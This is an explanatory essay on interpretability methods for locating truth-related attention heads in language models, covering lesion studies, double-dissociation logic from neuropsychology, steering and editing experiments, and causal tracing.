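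Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge. He selected them partly because they separate true statements from false ones, yet the model judged statements just as well without them, which counts against the idea that truth is found in a few heads. Other heads may carry the same information, or the model may use these ones mainly to resist pressure. A general tendency to agree would also explain the rise to 81%, although it should have affected the model's judgements of statements too. Removing the heads didn't change accuracy in Qwen3-8B either, but accuracy there was already 50%, which is chance level for a true/false judgement, so the test could not have shown a loss of ability.

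In the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages did not have the expected effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, with backup heads making up for the loss. Redundancy could explain any lesion that has no effect, so this account needs independent evidence, and there is some. One direction in Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream separates mistaken users from correct ones. Removing it from the whole stream, regardless of which components wrote it, raised agreement with mistaken users by 27 percentage points. A more direct test would be to find the backup heads and remove them too.

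### A probe for what the model knows

Teplica and colleagues used lesions to study a related signal, a model's confidence that it knows the answer to a question. They sampled 32 answers per question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict what share would be correct. Then they set whole attention and MLP layers to zero, one at a time, in eight models on up to five datasets. If the model's confidence comes from the same parts as its answers, the same layers should matter for both.

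This was broadly what they found. The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33. In a patching experiment, they also blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi", and restored the model's internal state at one place at a time. The recovery of the probe's output predicted the recovery of the answer with an $R^2$ above 0.6 in most cases. They conclude that confidence and answers largely share the same circuits.

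General disruption could explain much of this. The probe reads the last layer of the same model that generates the answer, so a lesion that stops the model from processing the question properly will affect both the probe's result and the answer. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to produce coherent language. Their statistical test compares the results with randomly shuffled layers, which shows that the two effects are correlated but doesn't identify the cause.

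The exceptions are more informative. When the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring its state at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google". The researchers suggest that the model has heads that keep it from repeating words in the question. Whatever the cause, a general loss of function could not have moved these two measures in opposite directions.

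## Double dissociation: separating truth from other abilities

Suppose that removing the truthful heads makes a model worse at judging whether statements are true, but that it can still judge whether they sound natural. This wouldn't show that the heads deal with truth in particular rather than language in general, because judging truth may just be the more fragile ability. In that case, removing many other sets of heads would have the same effect.

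### Why one lesion is not enough

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed this problem in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions: whether other areas are involved in visual discrimination, and whether the temporal lobes do anything else. Showing that the damage spares discrimination by touch doesn't answer the second question, because touch may withstand more damage.

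In Lashley's rats, for example, destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed their ability to run a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler one after losing up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore impair performance on the complex maze and spare it on the simpler one, although no part of the cortex is specific to complex mazes.

Teuber's solution was to look for a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, with the opposite effect. If touch were only harder to impair than vision, no lesion should impair touch and spare vision. He called this pair of opposite effects a double dissociation.

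### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 90% both at judging truth and at judging whether a sentence sounds natural, where guessing would score 50% on each task. Set T contains the heads whose outputs best separate true from false statements, and set N contains those whose outputs best separate natural from unnatural ones.

| Heads removed | Truth judgement | Naturalness judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
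| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set T | 60% | 88% |
| Set N | 87% | 62% |

Removing T lowers performance by 30 points on truth and 2 on naturalness, while removing N lowers it by 3 on truth and 28 on naturalness. The first result could occur just because truth judgement is easier to disrupt, but that can't explain the second.

The important comparison is between the two lesions on the same task. If $A$ is the score on a task after a lesion, we can measure the crossover as

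$$X = \min\big(A_{\text{truth}}(N) - A_{\text{truth}}(T),\; A_{\text{nat}}(T) - A_{\text{nat}}(N)\big)$$

which is the smaller of 27 and 26 points. Both differences must be positive for the lesions to cross.

Comparing the two tasks after each lesion can misleadingly suggest opposite deficits. Suppose light damage leaves the model at 65% on truth and 85% on naturalness, while heavy damage to the same heads leaves it at 62% and 52%. The lightly damaged model is better at both tasks, so $X$ is −3, even though truth is its weaker task and the heavily damaged model's stronger one. A single shared resource could produce these scores if truth judgement fell early and then levelled off, while naturalness judgement held up longer and then collapsed. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, warns against inferring separate modules from such resource artefacts.

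A good control doesn't remove the need for a crossover. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effects of removing four selected heads from a model, and of removing four other heads in the same layer:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the target task | Error in predicting text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four control heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |

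The task depends much more on the four selected heads than on the four control heads. But removing the selected heads also harmed text prediction slightly more than removing the control heads did, so the comparison doesn't show that the selected heads are specific to the task. This is a single dissociation, because a double dissociation would also require that removing the control heads harm text prediction more than removing the selected heads does.

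### Double dissociations without separate modules

Neuropsychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut published a counterexample based on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". Two patients had opposite difficulties:

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
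| --- | --- | --- |
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

The scores cross by 31 points, but this pattern doesn't by itself show that the brain handles abstract and concrete words separately. Plaut reproduced it in a network that had no such division. The network had learned to read 40 words by converting spelling into meaning and meaning into sound, and an extra group of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the right meaning.

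Cutting connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. Every word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. The network represented concrete words with many features of meaning and abstract words with few, so concrete words relied more on the clean-up units. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged sets of connections modules.

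If sets T and N showed the same pattern, we could conclude that truth judgement relies more on T than naturalness judgement does, and less on N. Both tasks might still use both sets. For example, set T might retrieve facts about the places named in each sentence the model reads, even though those facts matter less for judging how the sentence sounds.

Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives everyday examples of double dissociations. One person is allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Backup strategies can also create a double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. Attention heads can also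 compensate for each other, so a crossover between T and N might reflect which heads have backups for which task.

Juola and Plunkett (2000) make a statistical objection in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explain them as the tails of a bell curve. Most damage affects both tasks about equally, but by chance some affects one task much more than the other. This is a serious problem in neuropsychology because, as Bullinaria points out, the best-known patients are those with the clearest dissociations.

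Searching through a thousand heads can turn up an apparent double dissociation even if no head is specialized. Suppose the damage to truth minus the damage to naturalness varies around zero from head to head, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The most extreme of 1,024 heads would then be about 6.5 points from zero in each direction, and those two heads would look like a double dissociation. A larger test set wouldn't necessarily help, because the differences could be real without any head being specialized. Interpreting such a pair requires knowing how often unselected heads give an equally large crossover.

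Bullinaria and Chater reached a more favourable conclusion in 1995. They trained networks on regular items, which follow a shared rule, and irregular ones, which don't. Training pushes regular items further past the threshold for a correct answer, so it takes more damage to make the network get them wrong. In small networks, damage could affect either kind more, because a single unit sometimes had a very large effect. As the networks grew and spread the work over more units, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only the single dissociation in which damage affects irregular items more.

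Bullinaria offers a way to check whether a network is distributed enough. If $c_{ij}$ is what unit $j$ contributes to output $i$, the ratio

$$C = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

should be much less than 1. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, with others cancelling them. With 100 hidden units, very few were.

The same ratio can be calculated for a head's direct contribution to the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no". In a model with 1,024 heads, most ratios are probably small, but having many heads doesn't guarantee this. Ahmad and colleagues found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on a model's true/false verdicts. If the ratios for T and N are small and the lesions still produce a double dissociation, Bullinaria and Chater's results suggest that the two sets are specialized.

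Bullinaria later described an exception in which a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequent training also makes items more resistant to damage. Virginia Marchman had reported in 1993 that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, but she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Familiar wording could have a similar effect on truth judgements, so the two tasks need equally familiar sentences.

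### Reversed association

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that even a crossover does not prove that two abilities depend on separate processes. A single process could determine how much weight the model gives to facts rather than wording. More weight on facts would make it better at judging truth and worse at judging naturalness. If removing T shifted the balance towards wording and removing N shifted it towards facts, the effects would cross even though both lesions act on the same process.

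Dunn and Kirsner therefore require a reversed association. In one pair of conditions, the scores on the two tasks must differ in opposite directions, and in another pair they must differ in the same direction. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out the reasoning. Let $p$ be the efficiency of a single process, and let the scores on the two tasks be

$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p)$$

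If each function only rises or only falls, then $t_2$ either always rises with $t_1$ or always falls with it. It can't do both.

Suppose that removing T and N together gives 58% on truth and 61% on naturalness. In order of their truth scores, the four conditions are then:

| Heads removed | Truth judgement | Naturalness judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T and N | 58% | 61% |
| T | 60% | 88% |
| N | 87% | 62% |
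| None | 90% | 90% |

Naturalness goes up, down and up again as truth increases, so no single process of this kind can explain the scores.

The argument fails if a score can rise and then fall as the process gets stronger. Accuracy can do this as a model's tendency to answer "yes" increases. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a model does badly if it nearly always answers "yes" or nearly always answers "no". Accuracy is highest somewhere in between, and the best level may differ between the two tasks. Lesions that only changed this tendency could then produce a reversed association. Using AUROC instead of accuracy avoids this problem, because a uniform shift towards "yes" doesn't change the ranking of the statements.

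Dunn and Kirsner also thought that a reversed association required independent processes. Kadlec and van Rooij refute this with an example in which $p_1$ completely determines $p_2$:

$$p_2 = -p_1^2, \qquad t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$$

The score $t_1$ rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the other score rises steadily with $p_1$, the two scores show a reversed association. Such dependence is normal in a transformer, because the output of later heads depends on what earlier heads write. A reversed association between T and N would therefore show that more than one process is involved, but not that the processes are independent.

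### Evidence rather than proof

Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms when they explain it better than the alternatives do. Teuber had made a stronger claim, calling double dissociation "conclusive proof" of specific function, but the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Davies replies that no scientific theory follows logically from its evidence, and that nobody dismisses reaction times for that reason. The network models are valuable because they supply alternative explanations to compare.

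This seems the right way to treat attention heads, and the comparison is easier with heads than with patients. Researchers can measure how often damaging random sets of heads produces a double dissociation, vary the amount of damage to look for a resource artefact, and calculate whether one head dominates the output.

Two patients have different brains, so comparing them requires assuming that their minds were organized in the same way before the damage. Researchers studying attention heads can also avoid this assumption by taking both sets of heads from the same model.

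### Dissociations in language models

Most attempts to find dissociations in language models have concerned language and reasoning, since brain damage often impairs one without the other. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) adapted the language localizer from neuroscience. It gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. A unit is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units.

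In ten models, setting a selected 0.125% of the units to zero reduced scores on three language benchmarks, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations. Setting the same number of random units to zero had an effect of 0.1. The three random sets used for each model matched the selected units only in number, so the selected units could be more important for everything the model does.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the dissociation between language and thought seen in humans. A model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails any task presented in words. They also looked for units specialized for demanding reasoning, which they found in only three of ten models, and for understanding other people's beliefs, which they found in only four.

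*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found a much clearer separation across six models and 46 tasks. It selected neurons by their estimated effect on a task, not by their response to sentences. Removing neurons that mattered for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors, but their reasoning stayed largely intact. Without the neurons selected for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is close to a double dissociation, though the evidence that language survives the loss of reasoning neurons comes from inspecting the models' answers.

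*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared the components that five models use for grammar and for arithmetic. The overlap between the components for two tasks depended mostly on whether the tasks were both linguistic or both arithmetical, and less on shared vocabulary or similar sentence structure.

Two abilities can also separate in only one direction. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing components for facts about countries barely changed accuracy on other tasks, apart from a slight drop in translation. But removing components for changing verb forms reduced accuracy on every task, in some cases to 62–73%. Someone who tested only the country components might have concluded that the model handles facts and verbs separately.

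*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest crossover for attention heads. It studies two kinds of head that copy earlier text: token heads, which copy one fragment at a time, and concept heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The researchers identified both by patching each head's output from one prompt into another and measuring whether this raised the probability of the next random token (for token heads) or of the second fragment of a word such as "waxwing" (for concept heads).

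They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with averages and tested the model on 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either removal, as expected if either kind of head can do it, so neither removal simply destroyed the ability to copy. Without 32 of its token heads, the model paraphrased a passage it was supposed to repeat word for word.

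The result was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the separation was weaker for single-token words. But Feucht and colleagues selected the heads and tested them on different tasks, which makes a lucky selection less likely.

They also ran a patching experiment, which reveals more than ablation does about what information the heads carry. They took the outputs of concept heads on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them while the model processed a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Copying the outputs of a different group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the word. The two groups therefore carried different information. A similar test for truthful heads would try to change a model's verdict without changing the topic or style of its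 answer.

### Artificial aphasias

Two studies from 2026 used symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms.

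Damage to attention and damage to MLPs caused symptoms in similar shares of outputs (56.8% and 59.4%), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP damage more often made the meaning unclear or caused the model to drift off topic. Attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and errors resembling speech sounds. The difference persisted when Roll and colleagues matched lesions by the total number of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it. However, the difference was small, and the pattern of symptoms was very different from that in human patients. In models with seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

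*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to produce particular types of aphasia in language models by removing attention heads. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and fragmented, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy people. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and ranked its heads by how much removing each one made the answer resemble the chosen type. Then they removed the top heads together until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, and restored any heads whose removal wasn't needed.

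The search succeeded in 15 of 22 cases for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. These successes don't establish a double dissociation, because the two lesions of the same model typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller one, and overall they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too. On other prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had therefore found heads whose removal produced the intended failure on one answer, rather than heads for grammar or meaning.

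*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared two kinds of attention head in models answering questions about everyday situations. Content-sensitive heads respond to changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. Abstraction-sensitive heads respond to changes that should, such as replacing "north" with "south". In gemma-4-12b, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the similarity between the model's pattern of answers and people's more than removing random heads did. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did.

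This isn't a double dissociation, because no second task depended more on the abstraction-sensitive heads. Layer may also explain part of the difference, since content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and Roll and colleagues found that damage to early layers was generally more harmful. The random heads came from the rest of the model and did not control for layer.

### Truthful heads remain untested

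There appears to be no published double dissociation on heads selected with truth probes. The nearest experiment is in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), which identifies "hallucination heads" and "non-hallucination heads". Disabling the hallucination heads typically changes wrong answers into right ones, and disabling the non-hallucination heads does the opposite. But both effects are on the same task, so it could be that some heads help the model answer and others hinder it, without either group being specific to truth.

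Genadi and colleagues compared the direction that predicts whether a model will give in to a user with earlier "truthful" directions. They found limited overlap and suggest that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure have distinct mechanisms. Comparing directions isn't enough to establish this, as Ying and colleagues showed with truth probes. Pandey's ablation in Gemma-2-2B is more direct evidence, because it made the model more likely to give in without harming its judgement of statements. This is half of a double dissociation. Completing it would require finding a set of heads whose removal makes the model worse at judging statements but no more likely to give in.

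### A design for truthful heads

A test could use the same sentences for both tasks and change only the question: "Is this true?" or "Does this sound natural?"

| Sentence | True | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | Yes |
| In France Paris it is located | Yes | No |
| In Japan Paris it is located | No | No |

Since the sentences are the same, differences in topic, length or familiarity between two sets of sentences can't explain a dissociation. The test should also be balanced for negation.

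The tasks must be equally difficult for the intact model, and equal accuracy isn't enough to ensure this. A model could get 90% right on both tasks but have a large gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" on one and a small gap on the other. Damaging the model would then lower accuracy on the second task first. The researcher should therefore choose sentences for which the gap is about the same size on both tasks.

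The researcher would train the probes, select the heads and test the lesions on separate sets of sentences, using the same method for T and N. T and N should have the same number of heads in each layer. If many heads qualify for both, the researcher should report the overlap and leave those heads out, although this limits what the result can show about the original selection.

Removing the heads completely gives only one point per set, so it is better to move their outputs 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way towards their averages and plot the truth score against the naturalness score at each step. All the points should lie on the same curve, apart from measurement error, if both sets affect one shared resource, but they can follow different curves if T and N affect different processes. Removing both sets together is needed to check for a reversed association.

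The lesions should also be equally severe. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares damage to comprehension with damage to production, measures severity by how far a lesion shifts the model's next-token predictions. The same measure, taken on unrelated text, would show whether removing T disrupts the model more than removing N does. The paper also withdraws two indices, one because its value depends on the scales of the two scores, and the other because a term common to both scores explains it. The size of $X$ depends on the scales too, but its sign does not, because each difference compares two scores on the same task.

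To find out how unusual the crossover is, the researcher would calculate $X$ for 1,000 pairs of random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Three or five random sets, as in the studies by AlKhamissi and colleagues and by Studdiford and Lupyan, are too few. A selected set no different from five random ones would score highest one time in six by chance. With 1,000 pairs, a crossover of 26 points would clearly be unusual if the random pairs rarely exceeded 5.

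Finally, the researcher should retest the same heads with sentences on another subject, such as medicine, and with differently worded questions. Selecting new heads would not show whether the original ones keep their roles. This step is necessary because lesions can fail on new prompts, as the aphasia lesions did.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The lesions cross on both datasets, and random pairs rarely do | The two tasks depend on T and N to different degrees |
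| The lesions cross only on the first dataset | The heads matter for those sentences or prompts, not for truth in general |
| Removing T harms both tasks about equally | T supports something that both tasks need |
| Removing T harms neither task | Other heads carry the same information, or the model doesn't use T for the judgement |
| Random pairs often cross as much as T and N | The selection has not found specialized heads |

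Even the best result would separate truth only from naturalness. The heads in set T might store facts about cities without representing whether any statement is true. To test this, a third task could have the model complete "Paris is in" without judging anything. If removing T harmed completion as much as judgement, the heads would more likely be involved in recalling facts. If removing T left completion intact, and removing another set of heads harmed completion but not judgement, that would be a reason to connect T with judging truth in particular.

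## Editing heads: whether successful steering shows where truth is encoded

Removing heads can show that a model needs them, but steering seems to offer more direct evidence of what they do. Researchers still infer that heads encode truth when changing a few of them makes a model truthful. Li and colleagues' intervention is the best-known example of such steering. *IDEEA* (2026), a more recent method, also ranks heads by probe accuracy and steers only those with the best probes. It takes accuracy near chance to mean that a head has "no meaningful representation of the concept".

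Inferring from successful steering that the edited heads encode truth requires a comparison with other heads, because the same edit might work just as well there. Wang and Veitch made this comparison twice, with different kinds of edit, and got opposite results.

### Selected heads against random heads

Wang and Veitch steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes in Alpaca-7B, one of the models in the original study. They also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads, calculating the steering vectors in the same way and trying a range of strengths. Language models trained as graders scored Alpaca's written answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

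Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, while steering the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would have reported, on this evidence alone, that truth is localized in the selected heads.

### Searching for the best edit

The difference between two averages is an easy steering vector to calculate, but it need not be the best one for a given head. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the edit that did most to make the answers truthful while keeping them informative. TruthfulQA supplies a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to each question $x$, which is what preference training requires. They used a form of it called IPO, which minimizes

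$$\left[\log\left(\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer, and $\pi$ is the probability after the edit. Training makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one, but only up to a target set by $\tau$. Suppose the original model gives the false answer four times the probability of the true one. With $\tau = 0.5$, the target is to multiply the odds of the true answer by $e^1$, or about 2.7, which leaves the false answer about 1.5 times as likely as the true one. With $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the true answer becomes 37 times as likely as the false one. Wang and Veitch tried values of $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

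They restricted the edit to a simple form. In each layer it detects one pattern in the heads' outputs and adds one vector in response, which makes it a rank-one change to the layer's output matrix:

$$x_{l+1} = x_{l+1}^{\text{orig}} + \langle r_l, o_l\rangle \sum_{h \in S_l} Q_l^h b_l^h$$

The vector $o_l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in layer $l$, and $r_l$ and $b_l^h$ are learned during training. The product $\langle r_l, o_l\rangle$ sets the strength of the edit, which can therefore vary from token to token. Li and colleagues instead added the same vector every time. The sum covers only the chosen heads $S_l$, so the edit enters the residual stream only through them.

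As a benchmark, Wang and Veitch let the edit use every head in every layer. This gave almost perfect scores for both truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ordinary steering. Restricting the edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well. In many cases, so did restricting it to the same 16 random heads that had performed badly before.

Editing sixteen heads might give enough flexibility to produce any behaviour, so the researchers also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of the 24 matched the benchmark, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, between about 70 and 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would also match it. The other 19 fell short, so the choice of head does matter when only one is edited, but high probe accuracy was not what made a head suitable.

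These edits are less local than they appear. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, only $b_l^h$, the part that writes, is restricted to the chosen heads. The vector $r_l$ can draw on all 32 heads in the layer, so when an edit writes through a random head, its strength could still depend on a neighbouring head that separates true from false statements. To rule this out, one would have to restrict $r_l$ to the chosen heads too, or keep the strength constant.

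### Why the first comparison misled

The first comparison used the same activations to select heads and to compute their steering vectors, so a head with a poor probe was likely to get a poor steering vector too.

The size of this effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that a head's activations vary equally in all 128 directions. If the averages for true and false answers were two standard deviations apart, the best linear probe would score 84%, about the same as the best head in LLaMA-7B. Wang and Veitch trained on 60% of the questions, which provide roughly 1,570 true answers and 2,010 false ones. With that much data, the estimated direction would have a cosine of about 0.98 with the real one. If the averages were only 0.1 standard deviations apart, the best probe would score 52% and the cosine would be about 0.25, so the steering vector would be mostly noise.

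Similarly, *IDEEA* advises leaving such heads alone because steering them adds a noisy direction and makes the model less useful. This is sensible when steering with averages, but the noise comes from estimating the vector, so a better method may still find a direction that works in the same head.

Ordinary steering does give some information about how a model represents a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well concepts' representations line up with the model's output, across 24 families of concepts. The measure peaked at 0.70 for continents, where steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the measure stayed below 0.05 and steering typically had an effect of less than 0.01. These steering vectors were made from averages, so they can only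 use a difference that already exists in the activations, a limit that optimized edits don't have.

### Whether the choice of heads helps

With optimized edits, the selected heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment kept one advantage over random heads, a slightly better score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. This version compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write neither, if both are improbable. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they don't regard their results as rigorous evidence even for that.

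*LoFiT* (2024) makes the strongest case that choosing heads matters. It first trains scaling factors for the heads' outputs and uses them to select about 3% of the heads. Then it discards the scaling and trains a fixed vector to add to each selected head. To test the selection, the study also trained such vectors for random heads and for heads chosen by probe accuracy. These are the multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA:

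| Model | Unedited | Random heads | Heads chosen by probes | Heads chosen by LoFiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Editing the selected heads worked better than editing random heads in all three models, by more than ten points in Llama 2-7B. But editing random heads still produced 61% of LoFiT's improvement in that model, 82% in Gemma-7B and 91% in Llama 2-13B. On a test of reasoning about family relationships, editing random heads worked better than editing those chosen by probes in all three models.

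The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things:

| | Wang and Veitch | *LoFiT* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads edited | 16, or a single head | 16 to 48 |
| Edit | A vector whose strength varies with the layer's activations | A fixed vector |
| Measure used to compare heads | Written answers, plus multiple choice | Multiple choice |
| Result for random heads | Often as good on written answers, slightly worse on multiple choice | Worse on multiple choice |

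*LoFiT* evaluated written answers. In Llama 2-7B, its method scored 58.9% for truthfulness and informativeness combined, compared with 42.6% for Li and colleagues' method. But the paper reports no score for random heads on that test, which is needed to check Wang and Veitch's main result.

The heads LoFiT selected were also specific to the task. Using heads selected for a different task lowered the TruthfulQA score by up to ten points, and in Llama 2-13B this could be worse than using random heads. So the choice of heads affects how well training improves TruthfulQA scores. The better heads may carry information about truth, or they may be well placed to change an answer's phrasing, and phrasing alone is often enough to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones.

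Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object that LoFiT selects heads using one kind of edit and then applies another. Their method learns the selection and the edit together, using a gate on each head that closes if editing the head doesn't help. With 200 training examples per task, it averaged 70.6% on commonsense reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 56.2% for LoFiT and 53.7% for the unedited model. The gates identify heads that are useful to edit, but those heads may not have carried the relevant information before the edit.

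*Steer2Edit* (2026) makes a different comparison. It found that editing attention improved truthfulness more than editing MLPs did, and claims that truthfulness control works through "sparse, localized attention interventions". But the method limits how many components it changes, so its edits would have been sparse in any case. The advantage over MLPs also isn't evidence that these particular heads are better than other heads.

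### Installing a behaviour or using a representation

An edit can make a model more truthful in two ways. It can use a representation the model already has, for example by giving more weight to a signal that an answer is false. Or it can add a new behaviour, such as replying to every question in the tone of someone correcting a myth. A pacemaker is like the second kind of edit. Its lead is often in the right ventricle, and it works there because the ventricle can pass on a signal, even though the heart's natural rhythm starts in the right atrium.

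Attention heads are easy places to install a behaviour, since they all write to the residual stream, which every later layer reads. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) even describes writing two components by hand, without training, into an otherwise unchanged language model. The success of such an edit would not be evidence of what the model had previously encoded there.

This distinction limits Wang and Veitch's conclusion as well as Li and colleagues'. Wang and Veitch write that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", but they showed that edits in many places can control truthful writing, not that all those places carry the same information. The selected heads might be the only ones that represent truth even if editing hundreds of others could also work. If editing had worked only at the selected heads, they might still have been just the best places to edit.

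An intervention can improve a model's score without adding anything to a head. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for heads whose removal helps a model. Setting at most three heads to zero raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used in the search. They state that this measures the effect of the intervention and does not show what the heads compute.

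Accurate probes can also give poor steering directions, as Genadi and colleagues found with probes on Gemma-3's MLPs. In *HeadEdit* (2026), probes on random subspaces of a model's final hidden state predicted whether a task required a tool, and larger subspaces gave better predictions, but editing along these subspaces had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

If an edit made a model rely more on a general representation of truth, rather than installing a new behavior, it should also help on questions unlike those in TruthfulQA, provided that the model knows the answers. Training with LoFiT on TruthfulQA raised Llama 2-7B-chat's multiple-choice score on that benchmark from 33.7% to 54.5%, but raised its scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU by only 0.2, 1.5 and 0.2 points. Li and colleagues' method lowered all three of those scores in the same comparison, although it had raised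 them in the original study of LLaMA-7B. The edits seem to have taught the model how to answer TruthfulQA more than they made it truthful in general. These results aren't conclusive, because few questions on the other tests invite a popular misconception.

### Where facts are stored and where edits work

The same problem arose earlier with individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, stores facts. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

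For 652 facts, they compared the tracing results with the success of ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single MLP layer to replace a fact with a false one. If the fact is stored in the layers that tracing identifies, edits there should work best. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

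This result may partly reflect how little variation there was to explain, since ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible change in every layer tested except the last. But it also held for three other editing methods and for other versions of the task, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit closely resembled tracing, by making the model produce the right answer from a noisy subject.

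Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They conclude that tracing identifies where the information is during normal operation, whereas editing identifies where a change would best alter the output.

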